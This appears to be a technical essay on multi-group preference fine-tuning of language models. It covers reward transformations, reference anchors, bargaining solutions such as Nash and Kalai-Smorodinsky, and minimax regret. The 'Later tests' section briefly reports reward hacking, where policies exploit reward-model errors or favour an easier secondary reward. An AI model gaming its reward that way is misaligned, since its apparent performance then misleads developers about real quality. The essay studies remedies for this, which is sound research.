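They call it the log-sigmoid-centred (LSC) transformation. Far below the reference, the transformed reward rises point for point with the raw reward, and above the reference it quickly levels off. Suppose that people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of producing the second response rather than the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't reliably distinguish two such responses, so the raw reward would change the policy a lot on very weak evidence.

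The transformation also gives a way to combine several rewards. Each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, has its own reward model and its own reference, and the aim is a response that is good on all of them. The separate reward models can't determine how often this happens. If a response has an even chance of being good on each of two properties, the chance that it is good on both could be anything from zero to one half. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the others. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is the sum

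Σ_i log σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y_ref,i(x))).

Their second theorem states that maximising this sum with the KL penalty gives the target policy for "good on every property".

In their example, one response beats each of two references with probability 0.9, and another beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The log-odds add up to about 4.4 for both responses, so a plain sum of rewards does not distinguish them. The probabilities of beating both references are 0.81 and about 0.45, and with β = 1 the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

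### How Wang and colleagues tested it

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on Anthropic's datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Two T5 models, each with 220 million parameters, supplied the rewards. For harmlessness, the reference was a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal isn't a suitable reference for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and aimed for the 85th percentile of their rewards. Two more models predicted the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, and they calculated the percentile from these by assuming a normal distribution.

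Wang and colleagues found that, for each property on its own, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the initial policy. When combining the two properties, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards. A response won if a larger T5 model scored it above the initial model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better, even for policies close to the initial one, where there is little exploitation of reward-model errors to prevent. They attribute that part of the improvement to the "good on both" effect.

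They also tried each half of the transformation separately on the helpfulness task. Centring alone performed about as well as the raw reward, and log-sigmoid alone, with the reference fixed at 0, performed worse. The algebra predicts this centring result for a single reward, so it isn't evidence against centring in max-min training, where the constant matters.

### From properties to groups of people

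Helpfulness and harmlessness are properties of a response, and the experiments did not involve groups with conflicting preferences. The constant still cancels for groups, because the cancellation depends only on the Bradley-Terry model. The independence assumption may be safer for groups than for properties, since one person's view of whether an answer is harmful can affect their view of whether it helps. If "good for group u" means that a randomly drawn member prefers the response to the reference, and the draws from different groups are separate, the judgements are independent by construction. The sum is then the log-probability that randomly drawn people, one from each group, would all prefer the new response.

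Maximising this probability may not pick the response that is best for the worst-off group. Suppose two groups prefer one response to the reference with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, and another with probabilities 0.55 and 0.6. The products are 0.45 and 0.33, so the transformed sum picks the first response, while max-min picks the second.

The priority that the transformed sum gives to a group that is behind depends on the reference. A small improvement for a group with gain g counts in proportion to 1 − σ(g). If two groups have gains of 0 and 2, an improvement for the first counts about four times as much as the same improvement for the second. Raising the reference by 6 points for both makes the gains −6 and −4. The weights are then almost equal, so the rule behaves like an ordinary sum. Wang and colleagues use a related effect to balance two properties. Lowering the reference for one reward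 makes it flatten out sooner, which directs training towards the other, so the references act like the weights in a weighted sum.

The two objectives also average at different stages. Suppose response A gives two groups gains of 2 and −2, response C gives them −2 and 2, and response B gives both 0. A policy that produces A and C equally often gives each group an average gain of 0, so under max-min it ties with one that always produces B. The transformed sum is −1.39 for B and −2.25 for either A or C, because the log-sigmoid penalises each response that gives a group a negative gain, regardless of the policy's other responses.

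### Later tests of the transformation

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, and DeepSeek-V3 judged its responses against those of the initial model. After correction for length, the policy trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of the comparisons. The LSC transformation with an 85th-percentile reference won 47.6%, which avoided a collapse but did not improve on the initial model. Their own method, which uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm and averages it over ten reference responses, won 70.8%. They found that centred transformations consistently had higher win rates than uncentred ones.

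The weak result for LSC comes from one setting with a very light KL penalty, whereas Wang and colleagues tried many penalty strengths. Fu and colleagues themselves found that a stronger penalty improved the win rate of the raw reward. They also trained on one reward at a time, so they did not test the rule for combining rewards.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study combining a main reward for correct answers with a secondary one for something easier, such as brevity, where both are pass or fail. Suppose the combining rule treats the two rewards alike and gives more credit for one success than for none. They prove that an idealised version of GRPO then ends up favouring the easy reward, as long as neither joint success nor success at the main task is certain. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model trained on the sum of the two rewards solved 22% of problems within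 four attempts. Giving credit for brevity only when the answer was correct raised this to 58%.

The theorem applies to the LSC sum if both rewards share a fixed centre, because each transformed reward then takes only two values and the sum is just the number of successes, rescaled and shifted. With a centre of ½, a failure counts as a 38% chance of being good and a success as 62%, so failing one test lowers the sum far too little for it to work as "good on both". The probabilistic reading requires rewards that are log-odds against a reference, which pass-or-fail scores are not. The theorem doesn't apply to taking the minimum on each response, because a response with one success then gets no higher reward than a response with none.

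### Choosing the reference

The reference can be the reward of a fixed response, the average reward over a reference policy's responses, or a high percentile of those rewards. Subtracting any of these removes the arbitrary constant in each group's reward, but the choice of reference can still change which group counts as worst off.

A fixed response is the easiest reference to explain to the people affected, because they can read it. But groups may feel very differently about it. If one group finds a canned refusal mildly annoying and another finds it infuriating, almost any real answer looks like a bigger gain for the second group, so max-min will favour the first. A reference can also be too good. If it is weakly Pareto-optimal and there is no KL penalty, the earlier derivation implies that the reference itself is a winner under max-min.

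Averaging over the reference policy gives each group an anchor of V_u(π_ref), which comes with a guarantee. Keeping the reference policy would give every group a gain of zero at no KL cost, for a score of zero. The best policy must score at least as high, so

min over u of [V_u(π) − V_u(π_ref)] ≥ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ 0.

According to the learned rewards, fine-tuning leaves no group worse off on average, though a group may do worse on individual prompts. This guarantee is weaker when the reference is a canned reply, because a policy that always gave that reply would incur a KL penalty. Bargaining theory also gives this kind of baseline if the existing model is what everyone gets when negotiations fail.

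A high percentile sets a more ambitious standard. Wang and colleagues advise choosing a reference that represents a good response, that the model can achieve, and that lies where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. But each group has its own 85th percentile, and one group may dislike the responses that reach another group's. There may be no policy that gives every group its anchor, so the guarantee above no longer holds.

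Percentiles also depend on how much a group's rewards vary. Suppose that, on one prompt, two groups' rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their 85th percentiles are about 1.0 and 3.1. A new policy gives the groups average rewards of 1.5 and 2.5. Group 1 is worst off if gains are measured from the mean. If they are measured from the 85th percentile, group 2 is worst off, because it is 0.6 below its anchor while group 1 is 0.5 above. The percentile favours groups that feel strongly about the differences between the reference policy's responses. A developer could defend this by arguing that such groups have more to gain, but then the anchor reflects a judgement about how much each group could gain as well as where it started.

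### Why the KL penalty is not an anchor

The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, but it doesn't tie the groups' values to that policy. It subtracts the same number from every group, so it can't change which group has the lowest value. *Projection Optimization* (2025) accordingly writes a single penalty outside the minimum over groups. At the reference policy the penalty is zero, but the group values could be 3 and −2 because of constants left over from reward training, and max-min would then start by helping the second group. The penalty limits how far a badly chosen anchor can move the policy, but which group benefits from the movement still depends on the anchor.

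### Win rates against the reference

Developers can also measure a group's welfare by how often its members prefer the new output to the reference, which requires no reward model. Stiennon and colleagues reported their main results this way. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger trained without it.

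For one response and one reference, the Bradley-Terry win rate is σ of the gain. Since σ is increasing, the group with the smallest gain also has the lowest win rate. After averaging, the group with the smallest average gain may not have the lowest average win rate, because σ flattens at both ends. In the table, the two prompts are equally common and the policy gives one response to each.

| | Gain on prompt 1 | Gain on prompt 2 | Average gain | Average win rate |
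|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | 63% |
| Group 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Group 2 has the lowest average gain and group 1 has the lowest win rate, so the two versions of max-min would train the policy for different groups. This reversal can also happen on a single prompt if the policy produces two responses with these gains equally often, or if there are two reference responses.

Measuring gains by win rate can also change which response is best for a single group. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that when rewards are random, the action with the best win rate can have a lower mean reward than another action. In the paper's simulations of such a case, GRPO with its usual normalisation chose the action with the lower mean in all 20 runs.

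Statistics give a good reason to prefer win rates at the top of the scale. Gains of 4 and 6 correspond to win rates of 98.2% and 99.8%, which take very many comparisons to tell apart, so the size of a large gain is mostly the reward model's extrapolation. Win rates also flatten differences at the bottom, which is harder to defend. When the gain falls from −3 to −6, the win rate drops by less than five percentage points, although the group finds the response far worse. A rule for protecting badly served groups should arguably respond to that. Wang and colleagues' logarithm keeps almost all of the three-unit difference in gain.

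Another kind of win rate uses only the order of the rewards. It scores each response by the percentage of reference-policy responses with lower rewards. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) calls this percentage the calibrated reward and shows that a policy's win rate against the reference policy, counted this way, depends on the reward only through that percentage. *InfAlign* (2024) estimates the calibrated reward by sampling several reference responses to each prompt and sorting their rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers can estimate it once, from a fixed bank of responses.

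Any increasing transformation of a group's rewards leaves these percentages unchanged, so they fix the unit as well as the zero point, but they do this by discarding the strength of preferences. A response that scores 0.1 points above every reference response gets 100%, although the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the group's members would choose it only 52% of the time. A group that only slightly prefers the new model's responses can therefore appear as well served as one that strongly prefers them.

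## Bargaining and the disagreement point

Economists who study bargaining also measure gains from a baseline, the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if the parties failed to agree. In fine-tuning, the groups are the parties, each policy is a possible agreement, and group u's anchor is d_u, the value it would get if the groups did not agree on a shared policy.

### Nash's solution

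In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asks how much two rational people should each expect to gain from a deal. He describes their situation by the utilities they get without cooperating and by a feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities an agreement could give them. The feasible set must be bounded, and a lottery between any two possible agreements must also be possible. Group values meet this second condition because a policy that follows π half the time and π' the other half gives each group the average of its values under π and π'. Nash considers only cases in which both people could gain.

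In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Under his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The product of these gains is 60, and no other deal has a higher one. Bill's 12 points can't be compared with Jack's 5, because Nash treats each person's scale as arbitrary.

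He derives this rule from four conditions:

- No other agreement makes both people better off (Pareto optimality).
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both people gain equally (symmetry).
- Replacing a person's utility u with bu + c, where b is positive, doesn't change which agreement the rule picks (invariance).
- If some of the agreements that the rule didn't pick become unavailable, it still picks the same one (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

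Only one rule meets all four. For several groups, it picks the policy that maximises

Π_u [V_u(π) − d_u], subject to V_u(π) ≥ d_u for every group u.

The proof for two people starts by rescaling their utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is at (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region bounded by the line on which the utilities add up to 2. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality require the solution to be (1, 1). Going back to the original set only removes alternatives, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

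Invariance holds for the same reason as in the example of Ana and Ben. If d_u is the value of an outcome under r_u, replacing r_u with b_u r_u + c_u changes the gain V_u − d_u to b_u (V_u − d_u). This multiplies every policy's product of gains by the same number.

With a KL penalty, developers would maximise Σ_u log[V_u(π) − d_u] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best policy satisfies

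π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(Σ_u r_u(x, y) / (β g_u)), where g_u = V_u(π) − d_u.

This solution again maximizes a weighted sum of group rewards, but here the disagreement point determines the weights. If one group gains half as much as another, each point of its reward gets twice the weight. If a group's rewards double, its gain also doubles, so its influence on the policy stays the same.

### Equal gains and equal shares

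Ehud Kalai's 1977 egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. Saglam traces the idea to the philosopher John Rawls. In fine-tuning, this solution corresponds to the max-min objective with each anchor a_u set to d_u.

Max-min and equal gains can differ when exact equality would be wasteful. Suppose response A gives three groups gains of 1, 0 and 1, response B gives them 0, 1 and 1, and the reference response gives them all 0. Only the reference gives all three groups the same gain. A max-min policy produces A and B equally often, for average gains of ½, ½ and 1. Bargaining theory usually avoids this difficulty by assuming that a party can throw away part of its gain.

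The egalitarian solution is not invariant to rescaling each person's utility separately, so it needs a common unit. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2012), Rachmilevitch describes a division at the core of bargaining theory between the Nash solution, which treats utilities as meaningless numbers, and the egalitarian solution, which requires them to have a concrete meaning. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the egalitarian solution to coalitions and still relies on comparing utilities between people.

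*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses an example to show the effect of the payoff unit. The European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1, and both get zero if the talks fail. If the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both set t at ½. Doubling the Union's payoffs leaves the Nash solution at ½ but moves the egalitarian solution to ⅔, where 2(1 − t) = t, so changing the Union's unit benefits the country.

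Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people. Their solution equalises each party's share of its largest possible gain,

(V_u − d_u) / (M_u − d_u),

where M_u is the most that party u could get from an agreement that leaves nobody below disagreement. Shifts and rescalings both cancel in this ratio, so the tariff stays at ½ in both versions of the example. The solution gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its replacement is individual monotonicity, which requires that nobody loses when more agreements become possible and the parties' best outcomes stay the same.

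The Nash solution can violate monotonicity. Suppose three responses give two groups gains of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Nash's rule picks the third. If developers find a new response with gains of (1, 0.7), the rule switches to it and group 2's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7, although neither group's best possible gain has changed. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would mix the new response with group 2's favourite, giving each group a gain of about 0.77.

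Kalai and Smorodinsky's own rule depends on options that it doesn't choose. Suppose A gives the two groups gains of 2 and 0, B gives 0 and 1, and C gives 1 and 0.5. Both their rule and Nash's choose C. If the developers then ban A, Nash's rule still chooses C. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, group 1's best gain falls from 2 to 1, so the policy shifts from C towards B until each group gains ⅔. This dependence is a practical drawback for language models because developers would have to estimate M_u from the policy with the highest reward for one group, which is where errors in the reward model matter most.

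### What would happen without agreement

Kıbrıs notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent and that any one party can cause disagreement. Groups of annotators have no such veto, because developers decide what to deploy. The disagreement point in fine-tuning is therefore usually hypothetical, and the solution is closer to an arbitrator's recommendation than to a prediction of how people would bargain.

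The table lists four candidates. Here π_v is group v's favourite policy and p_v is the chance of drawing group v in a lottery.

| Without agreement | Value of d_u | Do comparisons determine the gain V_u − d_u? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep the reference policy | V_u(π_ref) | Yes |
| Developers deploy no model | Group u's value for doing without | Only if people compare responses with having no model |
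| Each group gets its own model | V_u(π_u) minus its cost to the group | Yes, except for the cost |
| Developers deploy a randomly chosen group's favourite policy | Σ_v p_v V_u(π_v) | Yes |

Keeping the reference policy, π_ref, is a realistic fallback if people already use that model. Before a first release, however, π_ref is usually an intermediate version that nobody outside the company would get. Even where the fallback is realistic, a group that π_ref served badly may object to using it as a baseline.

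If developers deployed no model, people would turn to a search engine, a colleague or a competitor's product, and some groups have better alternatives than others. Comparisons between two responses don't measure how good those alternatives are. A canned refusal is a poor stand-in for having no assistant, because someone who receives one has already spent time asking. Developers could instead add "no assistant" to the options that annotators compare. The Bradley-Terry model would then place it on the same scale as the responses, although people may find it hard to judge an assistant's absence one prompt at a time.

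If every group could have its own best model for free, no shared policy would give any group more than it already had. A shared model can only be better for everyone if separate ones are expensive or poorly trained. Expense is hard to measure in reward units, because comparisons of responses don't show how many log-odds points a subscription fee is worth. Poor training mostly affects small groups, which supply few comparisons. It also lowers a group's disagreement value d_u, which can reduce the group's final value under the Nash or max-min rule and never raises it.

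Under the random draw, a lottery would settle disagreement by selecting each group v's favourite policy, π_v, with probability p_v. This lottery is itself a policy, so the groups could always choose to share it. The arbitrary constant in each group's reward cancels because the probabilities add up to one. But developers must first train a favourite policy for every group, and they must decide whether each group or each person has an equal chance of being drawn.

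### When no policy benefits everyone

Nash's formula needs at least one policy that gives every group u more than d_u. If d is the value of a weakly Pareto-optimal policy, no such policy exists. Every policy that leaves no group below d_u then gives at least one group zero gain, so the product is always zero and can't be used to choose between policies. Max-min, as derived earlier, selects the disagreement policy, possibly in a tie. For example, gains of (0, 0) and (0, 3) have the same minimum, although the second is better for one group and worse for neither. Developers can break such ties with leximin, or fix at d_u any group that can't gain and maximise the product of the other groups' gains.

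This happens whenever two groups have exactly opposed interests. In the earlier three-response example, the two groups' rewards always add up to one, so one group can gain only if the other loses. If the reference policy picks group 1's favourite nine times out of ten, no policy improves on it for both groups, and bargaining leaves group 2 with the same reward it had under the reference policy.

Bargaining over all prompts together can allow agreements that bargaining over each prompt separately would miss. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with one response that only group 1 likes and one that only group 2 likes. On the first prompt, their favourites are worth 4 points to group 1 and 1 point to group 2, and on the second prompt these values are reversed. A reference policy that picks at random gives each group an average of 1.25. Changing the policy on only one prompt cannot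 help both groups. But if the policy always gives each group its favourite response on the prompt it cares about more, both averages rise to 2.

If d isn't the value of any policy, as with free separate models, it may be impossible to give every group its disagreement value. The max-min rule still makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, but no longer guarantees that nobody loses. The product can be badly misleading without its constraint, since gains of −2 and −3 multiply to 6. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, deal with a similar conflict when they score optimisation algorithms. They specify how large a concession each party will tolerate and count solutions within those limits as acceptable. With groups of people, someone would have to choose the size of each group's concession, which amounts to choosing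 new anchors.

### Disagreement points in machine learning

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, used Nash's solution to train one neural network on several tasks. Their method, Nash-MTL, treats every training step as a new negotiation between the tasks. An agreement is a small change Δθ to the network's parameters, and disagreement means making no change. Task i's gain is g_i · Δθ, where the gradient g_i gives the direction and rate of its fastest improvement. Nash's solution is the update Σ_i α_i g_i, up to its overall length, with positive weights that satisfy

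g_i · Σ_j α_j g_j = 1 / α_i for every task i.

Each task's weight is the reciprocal of its gain, as in the KL-penalised formula above. If the gradients are orthogonal, α_i is 1/‖g_i‖, so every task counts equally regardless of the length of its gradient. Navon and colleagues assume that the gradients are linearly independent until training reaches a point where some weighted average of them is zero. Until then, some small change improves every task, so the bargaining problem has a solution.

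On QM9, a dataset of molecular properties, the bargaining method performed an average of 62% worse than single-task models, compared with 178% worse for training on the plain sum of losses. A simpler scale-invariant baseline performed 78% worse, which suggests that most of the improvement came from ignoring scale rather than from bargaining itself.

Developers could apply the same procedure to group rewards, and the additive constants would have no effect because they don't change the gradient of V_u(π). The disagreement point would move with the policy. If every step were small and the gradients exact, no group would end up below its starting value. The procedure would stop once no small change helped every group, and its path would determine how the groups shared the total improvement.

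Later methods keep the zero update as the disagreement point:

- *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives tasks unequal bargaining power by maximising Σ_i p_i log(u_i − d_i), where the weights p_i add up to one. For groups of people, these weights could reflect population sizes.
- *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) treats specialised subnetworks as the players when it combines their parameters.

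Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, included Nash-MTL among nine baselines for training language models on several objectives. One test used mathematics problems, with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the objectives. Nash-MTL improved all three with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base it improved only conciseness and clarity, while accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak. Improvement on every objective is guaranteed only for one small step with exact gradients, and language-model training estimates gradients from sampled responses. If d is fixed at the reference policy, the relevant comparison is between the final model and the starting one, and the drop from peak accuracy doesn't show that the final model was worse.

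*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2026) derives the disagreement point from competition between loss functions. The method divides a network's parameters into blocks, gives each loss function control of one block, and trains until they approximately reach a Nash equilibrium, where no loss can be reduced by changing only its own block. The losses at this point become d, and a second phase looks for parameters that reduce all of them. The paper tests the method on an image generator and on a network that solves a physics equation, not on a language model. With groups of people, this baseline would depend on how developers divided the parameters, so it would be a poor measure of what any group would have without an agreement.

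The second phase starts at d, where every gain is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Foglia and colleagues therefore replace each gain g with a smooth positive function, log(1 + e^(κg))/κ, plus a small constant. With their setting of κ = 5, a gain of 0 becomes about 0.14 and a gain of −1 becomes about 0.001. This keeps training stable but loses exact invariance to rescaling, because the function's curvature depends on the size of g.

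Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, study a mediator who knows only the direction each party wants to move from the current proposal. They prove that no algorithm can find the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in every standard problem from this information alone. In their example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. Their costs are x² and (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they don't agree. Both solutions are x = ½. Replacing the first party's cost with x⁴ doesn't change either party's preferred direction, but it moves the Nash solution to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62.

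Gupta and colleagues mention reward learning from human comparisons as a possible source of such distortions. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, choice frequencies reveal the size of reward differences as well as their direction, so the distortion doesn't arise. If the model is wrong, the learned rewards may stretch some differences more than others, and subtracting d won't correct this. The alternative Gupta and colleagues propose uses neither utilities nor a disagreement point. It moves the proposal in each party's preferred direction, with a weight equal to the proposal's distance from that party's favourite. They tested it on arranging agents in formation and choosing share portfolios, where the distance between two proposals is easy to interpret. Distance between the parameters of two language models is a much poorer measure of what a group gives up.

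Little work seems to apply Nash bargaining to groups of people in preference fine-tuning. The Nash objective of Zhong and colleagues comes close, but it sets the baseline by convention rather than by what each group would get if negotiations failed. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses Nash bargaining to assign credit during training, not to settle conflicts between groups.

### The case for a disagreement point

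A disagreement point gives developers a reason for their choice of zero that they can explain to every group: nobody should be worse off than they would be without the shared model. If d is the value of an available policy, both max-min and the Nash rule meet this condition, as measured by the learned rewards. The condition is also central to Nash's theory. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that its strict form, which requires everyone to gain, can replace Pareto optimality among Nash's axioms without changing the solution.

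Without a KL penalty, the Nash rule also gives each of n groups at least 1/n of the largest gain it could get without pushing another group below its disagreement point. This follows from the argument in the proof. If we rescale each group's gains so that its gain under the Nash policy is 1, no feasible policy has gains that add up to more than n, so no group can gain more than n unless another group's gain is negative.

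The Nash solution does not require a point of reward to mean the same to different groups. Economists usually conclude that it does not compare people's welfare, though the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions that conclusion. The solution does compare percentage changes in the groups' gains, so it will halve one group's gain if that more than doubles another's, even when the first group already had the smaller gain. A developer who wants strict priority for the worst-off group has to use the egalitarian version and accept a common unit of reward across groups.

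Protection from losses doesn't by itself produce an agreement. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had Qwen3-Next-80B play the representatives of three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. A single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the group that would have lost points voted no on all 83 offers that would have harmed one group. But the proposer rarely offered a plan that helped everyone. Each of the 60 games had two such plans among its four options, yet only six games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised this to 31. In fine-tuning, the developers' training algorithm acts as the proposer, and maximising the product of gains directs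 it towards policies that benefit every group.

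## Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best policy

Separate models make a poor disagreement point, because no shared policy can give a group more than its own best model would. They can still serve as a standard. On this view, a group is badly off to the extent that the shared model gives it less than a model tuned for that group alone. The shortfall is the group's regret,

R_u(π) = V_u(π_u*) − V_u(π),

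where π_u* is the policy with the highest value for group u. The minimax-regret objective picks the policy that makes the largest regret as small as possible:

min over π of max over u of [V_u(π_u*) − V_u(π)].

This is the max-min objective with the anchor a_u = V_u(π_u*). Adding C_u(x) to the group's reward doesn't change which policy is best for it, and raises both V_u(π_u*) and V_u(π) by c_u, so c_u cancels when we subtract one from the other.

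Minimizing the largest regret and maximizing the smallest gain over a reference can favour different groups. Suppose the reference policy gives group 1 its best value, 5, and gives group 2 a value of 0. Another policy would give them 4.5 and 4, and group 2's own best is 5. Max-min on gains keeps the reference, because the other policy lowers group 1's value by 0.5. Minimax regret selects the other policy, because it reduces the largest regret from 5 to 1. Under minimax regret, a group that the reference serves perfectly can't block improvements for everyone else, but it has no guarantee against losses.

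### The alignment gap

Chakraborty and colleagues use a regret of this kind in their theory. They write F_u(π) = V_u(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the KL-penalised objective of group u, and define the alignment gap of a policy π as

F_u(π_u*) − F_u(π).

Here and below, π_u* is the policy that maximises F_u, except where there is no KL penalty. Developers would get this policy by fine-tuning for group u alone.

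Their impossibility theorem gives a lower bound on a group's alignment gap when the model is trained on a single pooled reward. The bound rises as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. One step of the proof bounds the gap from below by a multiple of the squared distance between the pooled reward and the group's reward. This step fails if the two rewards differ only by a nonzero constant, because they then lead to the same policy and the gap is zero, but the squared distance is positive. The theorem therefore needs an extra assumption that fixes the constants.

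The gap itself does not have this problem. In the earlier population, four fifths of the labellers prefer y to y' with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. If β = 1 and the reference policy picks the two responses equally often, a model tuned for the majority picks y 90% of the time, one tuned for the minority picks it 10% of the time, and the pooled model picks it 74% of the time. The pooled model's alignment gap is 0.10 for the majority and 1.16 for the minority. A policy that picked each response half the time would have a gap of 0.51 for both groups.

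The training objective of MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' raw values instead of this gap, so the constants affect the result again. If reward training happens to add 5 to the minority's rewards, the majority has the lower value under every policy, and the algorithm produces the model that is best for the majority. The minority's gap is then 1.76, which is larger than under the pooled reward that the method was meant to improve on.

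### Regret as a distance between policies

With the KL penalty, regret has a simple exact form. The known solution for group u's own policy is

log π_u*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r_u(x, y)/β − log Z_u(x),

where Z_u(x) = E_ref[exp(r_u(x, y)/β)] is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. Subtract both sides from log π(y | x), multiply by β, and average over prompts and over responses from π. The result is

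β KL(π ‖ π_u*) = β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − V_u(π) + β E_x[log Z_u(x)].

The first two terms on the right are −F_u(π). Setting π = π_u* makes the left side zero, which shows that the last term is F_u(π_u*). Therefore

F_u(π_u*) − F_u(π) = β KL(π ‖ π_u*).

A group's regret is β times the divergence of the shared policy from the group's own best policy. The minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest of these divergences.

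*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related identity for text generated step by step. The value lost by following a policy other than the optimal one equals a discounted sum of KL divergences over the steps. That framework has one optimal policy, whereas minimax regret over groups has one for each group.

The identity also lets developers measure regret without a reward model. They can sample responses from the shared model and compute each response's log-probability under that model and under each group's tuned model. The average difference, times β, estimates the group's regret. This method requires one tuned model per group.

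As with other max-min objectives, the solution is the best policy for some weighted average of the group rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a policy of the same form for the average over users, but here the minimisation sets the weights w_u. Written in terms of the groups' own policies, it is a weighted geometric mean,

π(y | x) ∝ Π_u π_u*(y | x)^(w_u),

where the weights don't depend on the prompt, because regret is an average over prompts.

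A geometric mean favours compromises. Suppose group 1's own model picks three responses with probabilities 70%, 29% and 1%, and group 2's picks them with probabilities 1%, 29% and 70%. The minimax-regret policy picks the middle response 63% of the time, more than twice as often as either group's own model, and each of the others 18% of the time. Both groups have a regret of 0.78β. Running one of the two models at random would give each group a regret of 1.03β, because half of the responses would come from the other group's model, which usually picks a response that the group's own model almost never produces.

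### The zero point inside direct preference optimisation

Some developers may already be using this anchor without having chosen it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward with β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. After ideal training on group u's comparisons, the model is π_u*, and the implied reward is

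β log[π_u*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] = r_u(x, y) − β log E_ref[exp(r_u(x, y)/β)].

Rafailov and colleagues show that, among rewards that fit the comparisons equally well, DPO selects the one with E_ref[exp(r/β)] = 1 on every prompt. This choice is harmless when there is only one reward.

When there are several groups, the term subtracted from each group's reward matters. Suppose developers train one DPO model per group and put the implied rewards into a max-min rule with the usual KL penalty. Averaged over prompts, the subtracted term is exactly F_u(π_u*), so each group's zero point is its own best KL-penalised value. The developers would be minimising the largest regret, even if they thought they were comparing levels of welfare. This zero point is still better than the arbitrary constant in an ordinary reward model, because a DPO model's probabilities must add up to one, which leaves no constant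 free to vary.

The position of this anchor depends on β. When β is large, the anchor is approximately

E_ref[r_u] + Var_ref(r_u)/(2β),

the mean reward under the reference policy plus a term that shrinks as β grows. When β is close to zero, the highest reward dominates the average of the exponentials, and the anchor approaches the highest reward of any response that the reference policy can produce. For example, suppose that there is one prompt. Group 1 gives a reward of 1 to half of the reference policy's responses and 0 to the rest. Group 2 gives a reward of 4 to one response in a hundred and 0 to the rest.

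| β | Group 1's anchor | Group 2's anchor | Group with the larger regret under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.05 | Group 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.43 | Group 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 3.54 | Group 2 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 4 | Group 2 |

Developers usually choose β to control how far the model may move from the reference policy. Under this anchor, β also affects which group gets priority. Lowering β from 10 to 1 switches priority from group 1 to group 2, although neither group's comparisons change.

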